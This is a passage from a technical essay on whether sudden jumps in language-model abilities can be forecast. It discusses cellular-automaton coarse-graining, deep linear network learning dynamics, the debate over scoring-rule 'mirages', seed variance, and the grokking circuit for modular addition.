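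The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because an outcome can be predicted without an exact derivation. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life that show this. In "3-3 Life", a cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Starting patterns quickly shrink to a few small shapes that stand still or repeat. In "2-2 Life", the required number is two, and nearly every starting pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads forever. Anyone who has watched a few runs of either variant can predict the general outcome of the next.

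Bedau still counts both variants as weakly emergent because there is no shortcut for deriving the exact arrangement of cells. The general laws don't change this, because people find them by watching runs, and his definition allows only inferences that follow with certainty from the small-scale facts. A forecaster has no reason to exclude such laws. The ordinary Game of Life is harder to forecast, because it has no typical outcome and changing one cell can change everything that follows. Whether experience with earlier networks helps to forecast the next one depends on which of these cases networks resemble. Calling networks weakly emergent doesn't settle this, because all of these cases are weakly emergent.

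Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out only warnings issued before the training run. A developer who tests a trained model before releasing it would still learn about a new ability before the public does.

### Predicting less than everything

Israeli and Goldenfeld object that the argument from irreducibility depends on requiring infinitely precise predictions. Physicists usually want to know only large-scale features of a system, such as the pressure of a gas, and these may follow simple rules even if the details don't.

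They tested this on the "elementary" cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Some settle down at once, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured that most of the complex-looking ones are irreducible.

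Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a summary with fewer possible states, and looked for a new rule that uses only the summaries. They applied Carroll and Parola's test, comparing N steps of the original rule with one step of the new one, and required an exact match from every starting row.

Rule 146 shows how a random-looking system can pass. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three cells are black. Checking the possible neighbourhoods shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Those five can arise only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks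 were black at the start.

That is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. A run of 101 black cells under rule 146 will shrink to three after 49 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains, and we can calculate this without simulating the row.

The details of rule 146 remain as irregular as before. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in the starting row in a way that the summary ignores. The effect on the individual cells spread without limit, but the summarised history did not change.

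Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class of complexity that Wolfram had proposed. But they counted a rule as simplified even if the new rule was itself hard to predict, or if the summary discarded nearly everything or nearly nothing. Rule 110, the one proved irreducible, has summaries at both extremes. It can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can appear only in the starting row. One summary marks blocks with that sequence as black and all others as white, so it correctly but uninterestingly predicts that every block is white from the next step on. Another summary, with blocks of six cells, only reduces 64 block patterns to 63.

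The longer paper has a better example, an automaton with 14 states per cell that can imitate any other cellular automaton. Its designers had left some entries in its rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell stays unchanged, they found a four-state summary that never changes and that tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original. They also prove that an irreducible system can have a predictable part by constructing one. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, but the digits can be predicted on their own.

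So some features of a process can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. If only a simulation gives the exact state, it doesn't follow that only a simulation gives any answer. It is less clear how much this helps a forecaster. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try many summaries and keep whichever worked, and they conclude that the system determines which summaries are valid, while the observer chooses among those. A forecaster worried about dangerous abilities starts with a particular question, such as whether next year's model will be able to find software vulnerabilities, and that may not be one of the features that follow a simple rule.

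Sometimes the summary that follows a simple rule is also one that people care about. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, with black cells as cars. If each block of two cells is summarised by how many cars it holds, the blocks follow a simple rule whose three states correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams. The average loss of a language model behaves a little like this, but not every task score necessarily will. Israeli and Goldenfeld also limit their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and a trained network, with billions of individually adjusted parameters, is very different from a row of identical cells.

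### A jump with an exact formula

In at least one kind of neural network, an ability jumps during training and a short formula gives the time of the jump. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how "deep linear" networks learn. These networks multiply their input by one layer of parameters after another, with no other operation in between. A trained deep linear network can compute only what a single layer could, but its training is nonlinear because the layers multiply one another.

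The simplest version is a network that multiplies its input by one parameter, a, and then by a second, b. Suppose that the data call for an output s times as large as the input. The network's actual multiplier is u = ab, the strength of the association it has learned so far, and the loss is half of (s − u)^2. Each parameter's effect on the output depends on the size of the other, so training changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − u) and b at a rate proportional to a(s − u). If a and b start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and the two changes combine into

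T du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time and T is a constant that depends on the learning rate, the size of the training algorithm's steps. Smaller steps mean a larger T. While u is tiny, it grows in proportion to itself, which means very slowly at first and then faster. As u approaches s, the last factor shrinks and growth stops. If u starts at exactly zero, it stays there.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that under certain conditions a large deep linear network with one hidden layer learns many such associations at the same time, each obeying this equation with its own s. Each association links a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data, so anyone can calculate it before training begins.

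To find when the jump comes, consider the quantity ln(u/(s − u)). It follows from the equation that this quantity rises at a constant speed, 2s/T. It starts at ln(u0/(s − u0)), where u0 is the starting strength, and when u is half of s it equals ln(1), which is zero. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time at which the association reaches half its final strength:

t = (T/2s) ln((s − u0)/u0)

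For s = 1 and u0 = 0.001, the halfway point comes at about 3.45T. Reducing u0 to 0.0001 delays it to about 4.61T. If the association in the data is twice as strong, with s = 2 and u0 = 0.001, the halfway point comes at about 1.90T.

The starting strength affects how long it takes for the rise to begin, but not how long the rise lasts. For s = 1, going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about 2.2T with either of the starting strengths above. A smaller starting strength therefore makes the jump look more abrupt, because the same rise follows a longer period with no apparent change.

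The next table shows how the association with s = 1 changes from both starting points. The loss columns show how much of the initial loss remains.

| Training time | Strength, from 0.001 | Loss left | Strength, from 0.0001 | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.007 | 98.7% | 0.0007 | 99.9% |
| 2T | 0.05 | 90% | 0.005 | 98.9% |
| 3T | 0.29 | 51% | 0.04 | 92% |
| 4T | 0.75 | 6% | 0.23 | 59% |
| 5T | 0.96 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 10% |

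At time T, someone watching only the loss could tell little about when either jump will come. The two curves differ by about one percentage point, although one jump will come a third later than the other. An observer who knew the equation and the exact loss could still work backwards to u and calculate when the jump will come. But in real training the loss is noisy, and a network that learns a thousand associations has a single loss curve that sums all their contributions. An observer who knows s and u0 can instead calculate the time of the jump before training starts.

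This jump is collective, since neither parameter can raise u from zero by itself. It can also be derived from the equation, the data and the starting weights. It isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because one line of arithmetic can replace any number of training steps.

Real language models break nearly every condition behind the formula:

- They apply nonlinear operations between and within layers, so their learning doesn't split into separate associations.
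- The formula requires input patterns that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Words in text are heavily correlated.
- The starting weights must be balanced between the layers and already lined up with the patterns in the data. Real training starts from random weights, and different associations interfere with one another.
- The training steps must be tiny and use all the data at once. Developers train language models on random batches, with larger steps whose size the training algorithm adapts for each parameter.
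- The loss must be a squared error, while language models minimise the negative log-probability of the next token.

It is also unclear what would correspond to s for an ability like three-digit addition, which is probably not a single association. The formula therefore can't predict when a jump will happen in a commercial model. But it refutes the general claim that a nonlinear jump must be unpredictable, and it gives a small but complete example of a forecaster who fails with one set of information and succeeds with another.

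### Does nonlinearity make abilities irreducible?

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives the fullest argument that jumps are unpredictable in principle. He accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic and that each artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. He points out that without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer and the network could not learn complex patterns.

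Havlík then argues that the same nonlinearity makes networks extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 10^-10 could have the same effect as redrawing all of them. From this sensitivity and the network's overall complexity, he concludes that a model's abilities cannot be derived analytically from the behaviour of all its individual neurons, nor the neurons' behaviour from the abilities. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible" and makes a parallel claim about training data and the abilities a model draws from it. In his view, an ability becomes known only through its "realisation", a word he prefers to Bedau's "simulation" because the ability has to actually occur.

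How convincing this is depends first on what "the behaviour of every individual neuron" includes. If it leaves out the connections between neurons, the abilities don't follow from it, just as the voltages of three batteries don't determine the total voltage without the wiring. If it includes the connections, the weights and the inputs, anyone can derive a finished model's answers by carrying out the arithmetic. Havlík needs the stronger claim that there is no shorter way to derive them. Nonlinearity is not enough to establish that, because the equation for u is nonlinear and still has a one-line solution.

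A defender of Havlík could answer that deep linear networks lack the nonlinear functions he thinks essential. That is a fair reply, so the formula doesn't show that his conclusion is false for language models. It does show that nonlinear dynamics alone aren't enough to establish the conclusion.

Sensitivity looks like a better premise, since the formula for deep linear networks isn't sensitive in this way. A tenfold change in u0 shifts the time of the jump by only 1.15T when s = 1. But extreme sensitivity makes a system's path hard to predict, and its destination may still be easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that ends up circling in one of two regions. Tiny changes at the start alter every detail of its trajectory, but the region it ends up in can still be predictable. The experiment that Havlík cites fits this pattern. If nudging one weight is as disruptive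 as choosing new random weights, then the nudge affects an ability only as much as the choice of seed does, and researchers can measure that effect.

Havlík's comparison with heat also weakens his argument. He notes that physicists first wrote down laws connecting pressure, temperature and volume without knowing how molecules produced them, and that philosophers still dispute whether anyone can strictly deduce those laws from the mechanics of molecules, because the deduction borrows some quantities from experiment. But engineers could use the laws to predict how a gas would behave regardless of that dispute. A law can be an excellent forecasting tool even if it can't be reduced to the behavior of the parts. Language-model scaling laws already serve this purpose, although researchers fit them to data without deriving them from neurons.

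Havlík thinks that defining emergence by suddenness or unpredictability confuses the symptoms with the internal process, and that abilities which improve smoothly can be emergent too. *Emergence* takes a similar view. It defines emergence as novelty and lists unpredictability among its "subjective" characteristics, which nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. On this view, calling an ability emergent doesn't settle whether it can be forecast. Havlík also judges that predicting a model's abilities from its neurons or its data is "very difficult and probably impossible". That is a reasonable description of current knowledge about large models, but he has not shown that the limit is permanent.

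### Better theories, and when they arrive

A theory-relative failure comes from what the forecaster doesn't know, so a better theory or more information can remove it. For example, an observer who has only the early loss of a deep linear network can't predict when the jump will happen, but could calculate it if given s, u0 and the equation.

This helps little in practice if using the better theory amounts to doing the training run. A developer needs a theory that is practical to compute, relies on information available before the jump, and exists by the time the decision has to be made. The definition doesn't guarantee any of these. For instance, a theory might predict an ability perfectly from the weights halfway through training, which would be too late for a decision on whether to start.

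Broad's 1925 claim about silver chloride was a fair description of the science of his day. Within two years, physicists had the equations of quantum mechanics and used them to explain a simple chemical bond. But chemists had waited a long time for that theory with no way to know when it would come, and solving its equations for large molecules still takes a lot of computation.

Work on cellular automata has moved slowly for such simple systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all the two-state summaries of elementary rules for blocks of up to four cells, then had to stop for lack of computing power. A block of N cells has 2^N possible patterns, and a summary must make each one black or white, so there are 2^(2^N) candidates, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. In *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014)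 found a method for a related problem that needs much less computation, and reported that the ratio of rules that simplify to rules that don't rises strongly as the blocks get larger.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, then searched all pairs of elementary rules, for blocks of up to seven cells, on an ordinary laptop. Their program builds up a summary one pattern at a time. As soon as a choice leads to a contradiction, it abandons every summary that contains that choice. They found 56 simplifications that the first search, 16 years earlier, had missed, even though researchers had studied the 256 elementary rules for decades.

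### Principle, cost and knowledge

"Unpredictable" can mean that no possible method would predict the jump, that the known methods require too much computation, or that nobody yet knows what to calculate. A failed forecast alone doesn't show which of these is the reason.

Some questions about the indefinite future of an automaton that can imitate any computer, such as whether a pattern will ever die out, have no general method of solution, even in principle. That limit doesn't apply to a training run, which stops after a set number of steps and produces a model that someone can test on a finite list of questions. Missing information can still limit forecasts of training, because until someone has chosen the seed, a forecaster can give only probabilities for whatever depends on it. Irreducibility, if someone proved it for training, would be another limit in principle, but it would apply to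 exact derivations and set a minimum on the computation they require.

Limits that come from the amount of computation needed are less strict. Even rule 110 allows some savings, because many block patterns can appear only near the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that with blocks of 21 cells, someone could run the rule from then on with a lookup table about 3% of the full size. A constant saving like this leaves a process irreducible, and theorists tend to regard it as superficial, but it would be useful to a developer. If a calculation with a tenth of the compute of a training run could show what the run would produce, the developer could do it first and be warned of a jump.

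Limits of knowledge are the hardest to recognise while we are subject to them. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify 16 of their 256 rules, and did not know whether this was due to limited computing power or "something deeper". In their longer paper, they suspected computing power. They had numerical evidence, but no proof, that almost every automaton simplifies at a coarse enough scale. Some of that evidence counted trivial summaries like the one for rule 110, but the pattern held when they repeated one of the tests using only summaries that divide the states evenly. Song and Grochow leave open how to prove that a list of simplifications is complete. They also ask whether the search problem is in a class of problems where some brute force is probably unavoidable. If it is, finding the right summary would itself be limited by the computation it requires.

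If physicists could not tell these limits apart for a row of black and white cells, failing to foresee a jump in a language model is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it. In 2020, someone trying to predict how well the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would add three-digit numbers had no tested bridge law linking loss to correct sums. That was a limit of knowledge, since no result about irreducibility ruled out finding such a law.

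## When does the scoring rule create the jump?

The scoring rule is a known step between GPT-3's loss and its score on three-digit sums, because the test's designers chose it. A model gets a point only if its whole answer is correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps arise because rules like this turn gradual improvement in the outputs of larger models into a sudden rise in score.

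### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that, in a family of models, the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. A model with a loss of l on a token gives that token a probability of p = e^(−l), so p rises smoothly too.

Now suppose the answer has n tokens and the tester requires all of them to be right. If the model's chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on how it did on the others, its chance of getting them all right is p multiplied by itself n times:

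exact-match accuracy ≈ p^n = e^(−nl)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the first model lacked the ability and the last one had it, but counting wrong tokens would show steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use a similar measure, "token edit distance", which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. The contrast is greater for longer answers. When p is 0.6, exact-match accuracy is 8% for five tokens and about one in 27,000 for twenty.

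The paper acknowledges that errors are not independent. Suppose a model has a working procedure for 60% of the problems and gets every token wrong on the rest. Per-token accuracy is then 60%, as in the first row of the table, but exact-match accuracy is also 60% instead of 0.6%. Partial credit would give the same curve as exact match, and any jump would remain. The argument therefore depends on errors being scattered across many answers.

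We can apply the formula in reverse to GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums. If we treat each answer as four digits, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 32%, about 53% and about 95%. (Four is a high value for n, because some answers have only three digits and several digits often form one token.) A rise from 53% to 95% over a thirteenfold increase in size is much less surprising than a rise from 8% to 80%, but it is still a large improvement that the scoring rule doesn't explain.

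### Rescoring, counting and making jumps to order

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their account in three ways. First, they had models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^n predicts. This is some evidence that errors were scattered enough for the formula to work.

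However, OpenAI offered only four sizes of the model at the time, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Four points with a 26-fold gap before the last one can't show much about smoothness within that gap.

The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable measures of a task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found possible jumps under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled catalogue of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases used either exact match or "multiple choice grade", which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. This share is informative because BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, rather than scoring nearly every task in those two ways. Schaeffer, Miranda and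 Koyejo also took some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

Berti and colleagues object to the count's test for a jump, which was an "emergence score" above 100. The score is roughly the total rise divided by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. They add that the LaMDA result covers only three tasks. But BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations, so a search through them would probably find some abrupt curves by chance.

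For the third test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained autoencoders of different sizes to compress images and then reconstruct them. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as size increased. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced similar jumps with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. These results show that a scoring rule can be enough to create a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose that way.

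### Successes too rare for a small test

A small test can also hide progress, even if everyone agrees on the scoring rule. On a test with m questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1/m. A model that gets 0.6% of ten-token answers right, as in the first row of the table, has about a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A small test can therefore make a weak ability look absent and its later improvement look sudden.

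When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, including the smallest. Exact-match scoring and small test sets reinforce each other, because exact match makes small models' success rates very low, and detecting a low rate takes many problems.

A score of zero only sets an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model fails all of 100 questions, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail them all about one time in twenty. Sampling repeatedly on the same questions can also reveal rare successes.

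Berti and colleagues point out that the graphs of these rare successes use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as one from 0.1% to 1%. They ask whether the rise from 10% to 100% is still a significant jump, and it is. The larger test leaves that rise just as large, but it replaces the earlier scores of zero with numbers that someone could extrapolate.

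### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

A threshold can explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where p^n can't because each question needs only one choice. The model gets no credit while it ranks a wrong option slightly above the correct one, and full credit as soon as the order changes. But a whole test will jump only if many of its questions cross that threshold at about the same model size.

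Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that a score correlates much less with compute once the tester divides the correct option's probability by the total for all the options. The score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a question with four options. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among the three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the answer counts as correct, but if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, the answer counts as wrong. Even an accurate forecast of the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict whether the answer will count as correct.

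The Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. It gives 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on individual questions tracked compute no better under the Brier score than under the correct option's share of the probability. So although the Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in 2023, it did not make performance on individual questions predictable in 2024.

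Schaeffer and colleagues explain why these fluctuations need not cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them had enough to compete with the correct answer. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but among questions where the correct option has the same probability, the probability on wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

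### Replies to the mirage argument

For some tasks, an answer is useful only if all of it is right. Wei told Quanta Magazine that arithmetic is one of these tasks, and that the earlier reports of emergence were therefore sound. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far off. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000 and would be useless to an accountant.

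This reply shows that a jump in exact-match accuracy can be a real change in what people can do with a model, but not that the jump was unpredictable. A forecaster who cares only about correct sums can still use the number of correct digits to estimate when the model will produce them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo agree that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They also say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases appear to be mirages.

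Other critics say that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities persist even with continuous metrics or single-step tasks. Berti and colleagues cite sharp rises in partial-credit scores on modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, phonetic transcription and French-to-English translation. They also cite a study in which jumps on two knowledge tests persisted under continuous scores.

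Jacob Steinhardt's example of a jump in translation is weaker evidence than it looks. It used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that it is still a sharp metric. A three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence to match.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, repeating the same training with hundreds of different seeds, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. To check whether exact match was responsible, they also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which has no cutoff,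 and still found the two clusters.

The worst token is still a harsh measure, but Zhao and colleagues found the same split in ordinary loss for a pretrained model. In each of 80 runs, they took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models in one cluster scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while those in the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or better. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster. This shows that changing the metric can't remove every jump. However, because these were not full pretraining runs and the skill was largely a matter of format, the experiment provides little evidence about how often large models split in this way.

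The variation between seeds also makes it harder to say that an ability arrives at a particular size. In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. With only one model trained at each size, progress could look smooth or abrupt depending on which cluster each model fell into. A forecaster could predict the probability that a run succeeds, but that wouldn't tell a developer who trains one large model which outcome to expect from that run.

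The remaining reply is that researchers found the smoother metrics after they had seen the jumps, as CSET pointed out. To make a real forecast, they would have to choose the metric first, extrapolate it to a larger model, and convert the result back into the score that people care about. The last step magnifies errors, because a small relative error in p becomes a relative error about n times as large in p^n. Suppose a forecaster predicts that p will be 0.99, and it turns out to be 0.995. For a ten-token answer, the forecast is 90% and the result 95%. For a hundred-token answer, such as a short computer program, the forecast is 37% and the result 61%. A forecaster might therefore use the smooth metric to predict that an ability is coming and still be very uncertain about how strong it will be.

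### What kind of emergence is this?

When a jump comes from the scoring rule, the network can keep improving as it did before, without reorganising itself. Each token becomes slightly more likely to be right, and the score jumps. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence from bigger models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

That is too strong if it refers to the network, since even the ability to get a single token right emerges from many parts of the network working together. But the jump is sudden because the test's scoring rule is nonlinear. The rule either multiplies p by itself or changes the score only when one option overtakes another.

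The jump is therefore emergent relative to a theory that predicts the probability of each token but omits the scoring rule, and it stops being emergent once the theory includes the rule. This improvement is unusually easy to make, because testers know the rule before training begins.

Besides the scoring rule, forecasting exact-match accuracy requires the trend in p for the task's own answers, because the average loss over all text can hide that trend. It also requires the length of the answers and some measure of whether errors are scattered or concentrated in particular problems. For a multiple-choice test, the forecast requires the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The smaller models must also have taken a test large enough to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

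### How to tell a scoring effect from other jumps

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) distinguishes jumps created by the scoring rule from two other possibilities. One is a finite-size transition, a change that is quick but smooth in any real system and would be a perfect step only in an infinitely large one. The other is the formation of a new mechanism inside the network. The book synthesizes existing theory, and Zhao calls many of its formulas schematic, but the distinction leads to practical checks.

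Random networks of points give a simple example of a finite-size transition. If the points have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small clusters. Above one link each, a single cluster contains a sizeable share of all the points. The change happens over a range of roughly 0.1 links per point in a network of 1,000 points, and roughly 0.01 in a network of a million. In some theorists' models of abilities, the points represent regularities in the training data, and an ability appears once enough of them connect.

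Zhao writes the general pattern as

A = F((λ − λc) s^(1/v))

where A is the ability, λ is the quantity that someone varies (here the average number of links), λc is its critical value, s is the size of the system, and v controls how fast the transition narrows as the system grows. In the example, λc is 1 and v is 3. F is a smooth curve that stays the same for every size. This gives a test, because measurements from systems of different sizes should fall on one curve after rescaling. If they do, someone can estimate λc and v from small systems and forecast a larger one. Proving such laws for attention-based networks, beyond simplified linear ones, remains an open problem.

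| Source of the jump | What changes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Only the score changes abruptly | A continuous score on the same outputs rises steadily, and the rule reproduces the jump from it |
| Finite-size transition | The system passes a critical value | The rise gets narrower in larger systems, and the rescaled curves coincide |
| New mechanism | The network starts to compute the answer in a different way | Disabling an internal component removes the ability, and restoring its activity brings it back |

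After changing the metric, another check is to split the test into easy and hard questions. Suppose three models of increasing size get 60%, 50% and 80% of the easy questions right, and 10%, 20% and 40% of the hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall scores are 35%, 35% and 60%. The overall score stays flat and then jumps, although performance on the hard questions improved with each increase in size.

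The prompt needs checking too, because a model may have gained the ability to work out the task from examples rather than the ability the test is named after. Zhao recommends comparing prompts that contain examples, instructions alone, or neither. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues that tested four model families on 22 tasks without examples in the prompt. The jumps vanished on all but two, one that relied on memory and one that relied on formal knowledge of language. Berti and colleagues doubt that this result applies to more recent models, which do far better on reasoning tests.

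These checks can't rule out a new mechanism, because a jump can have more than one cause. A network might slowly acquire several components, combine them into a new procedure, and then be scored only on complete success. Researchers can't identify such a procedure from scores alone, so they have to intervene inside the network, for instance by disabling a component or copying its activity from a run that succeeded into one that failed.

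## What changes inside a network when an ability forms abruptly?

Researchers have traced at least two jumps to identifiable parts of a network. In one, a very small network learns to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. In the other, language models learn to continue repeated text. Both jumps happen during a training run, so they don't directly explain why a larger model can do something that a smaller one can't. Researchers have proposed several theories of how networks acquire many abilities, to link jumps during training to differences between model sizes and to explain why the average loss can stay smooth.

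### Learning a rule long after memorising the examples

On a clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. This is addition modulo 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on operations of this kind. The networks were transformers, like nearly all language models, but had only about 400,000 parameters. For each operation, the researchers trained a network on part of the full table of results and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

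A network can memorise the training entries in a table without getting better at the other entries. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect there. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

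They turned off weight decay for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so parameters that do nothing useful shrink towards zero. On a related task, a network trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as it did with most of the other settings they tried.

The delay also depends on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to reorder five objects, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test entries rose more or less together.

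### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. For a given frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of ka/113 of a full turn. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle, and does the same for b.
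2. The middle layers multiply and combine these sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. One of the identities they use is cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The wrapping round happens automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

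The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. A single frequency would leave near ties. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the correct one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also found that ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, carried the result. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

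Five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry describe what more than 200,000 parameters compute. Krakauer and colleagues want to see this kind of compact internal description before they call an ability emergent.

The ability also depends on several parts working together. The layer that turns numbers into angles, the neurons that multiply, and the output layer must all use the same frequency, and none of them is useful for addition without the others. But different frequencies don't interact in this way, and the network adds up their contributions.

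### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could measure how it had grown during training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a jump and help to cause it. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the circuit improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when they remove only those frequencies, and it rises when the network switches from relying on memorised answers to relying on the circuit.

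| Passes through the training data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The jump in test performance therefore comes after the network has built the circuit. Until the jump, the memorised material is still in the weights and causes wrong answers to new sums. Because the circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does, weight decay gradually removes the memorised material, and the test loss drops.

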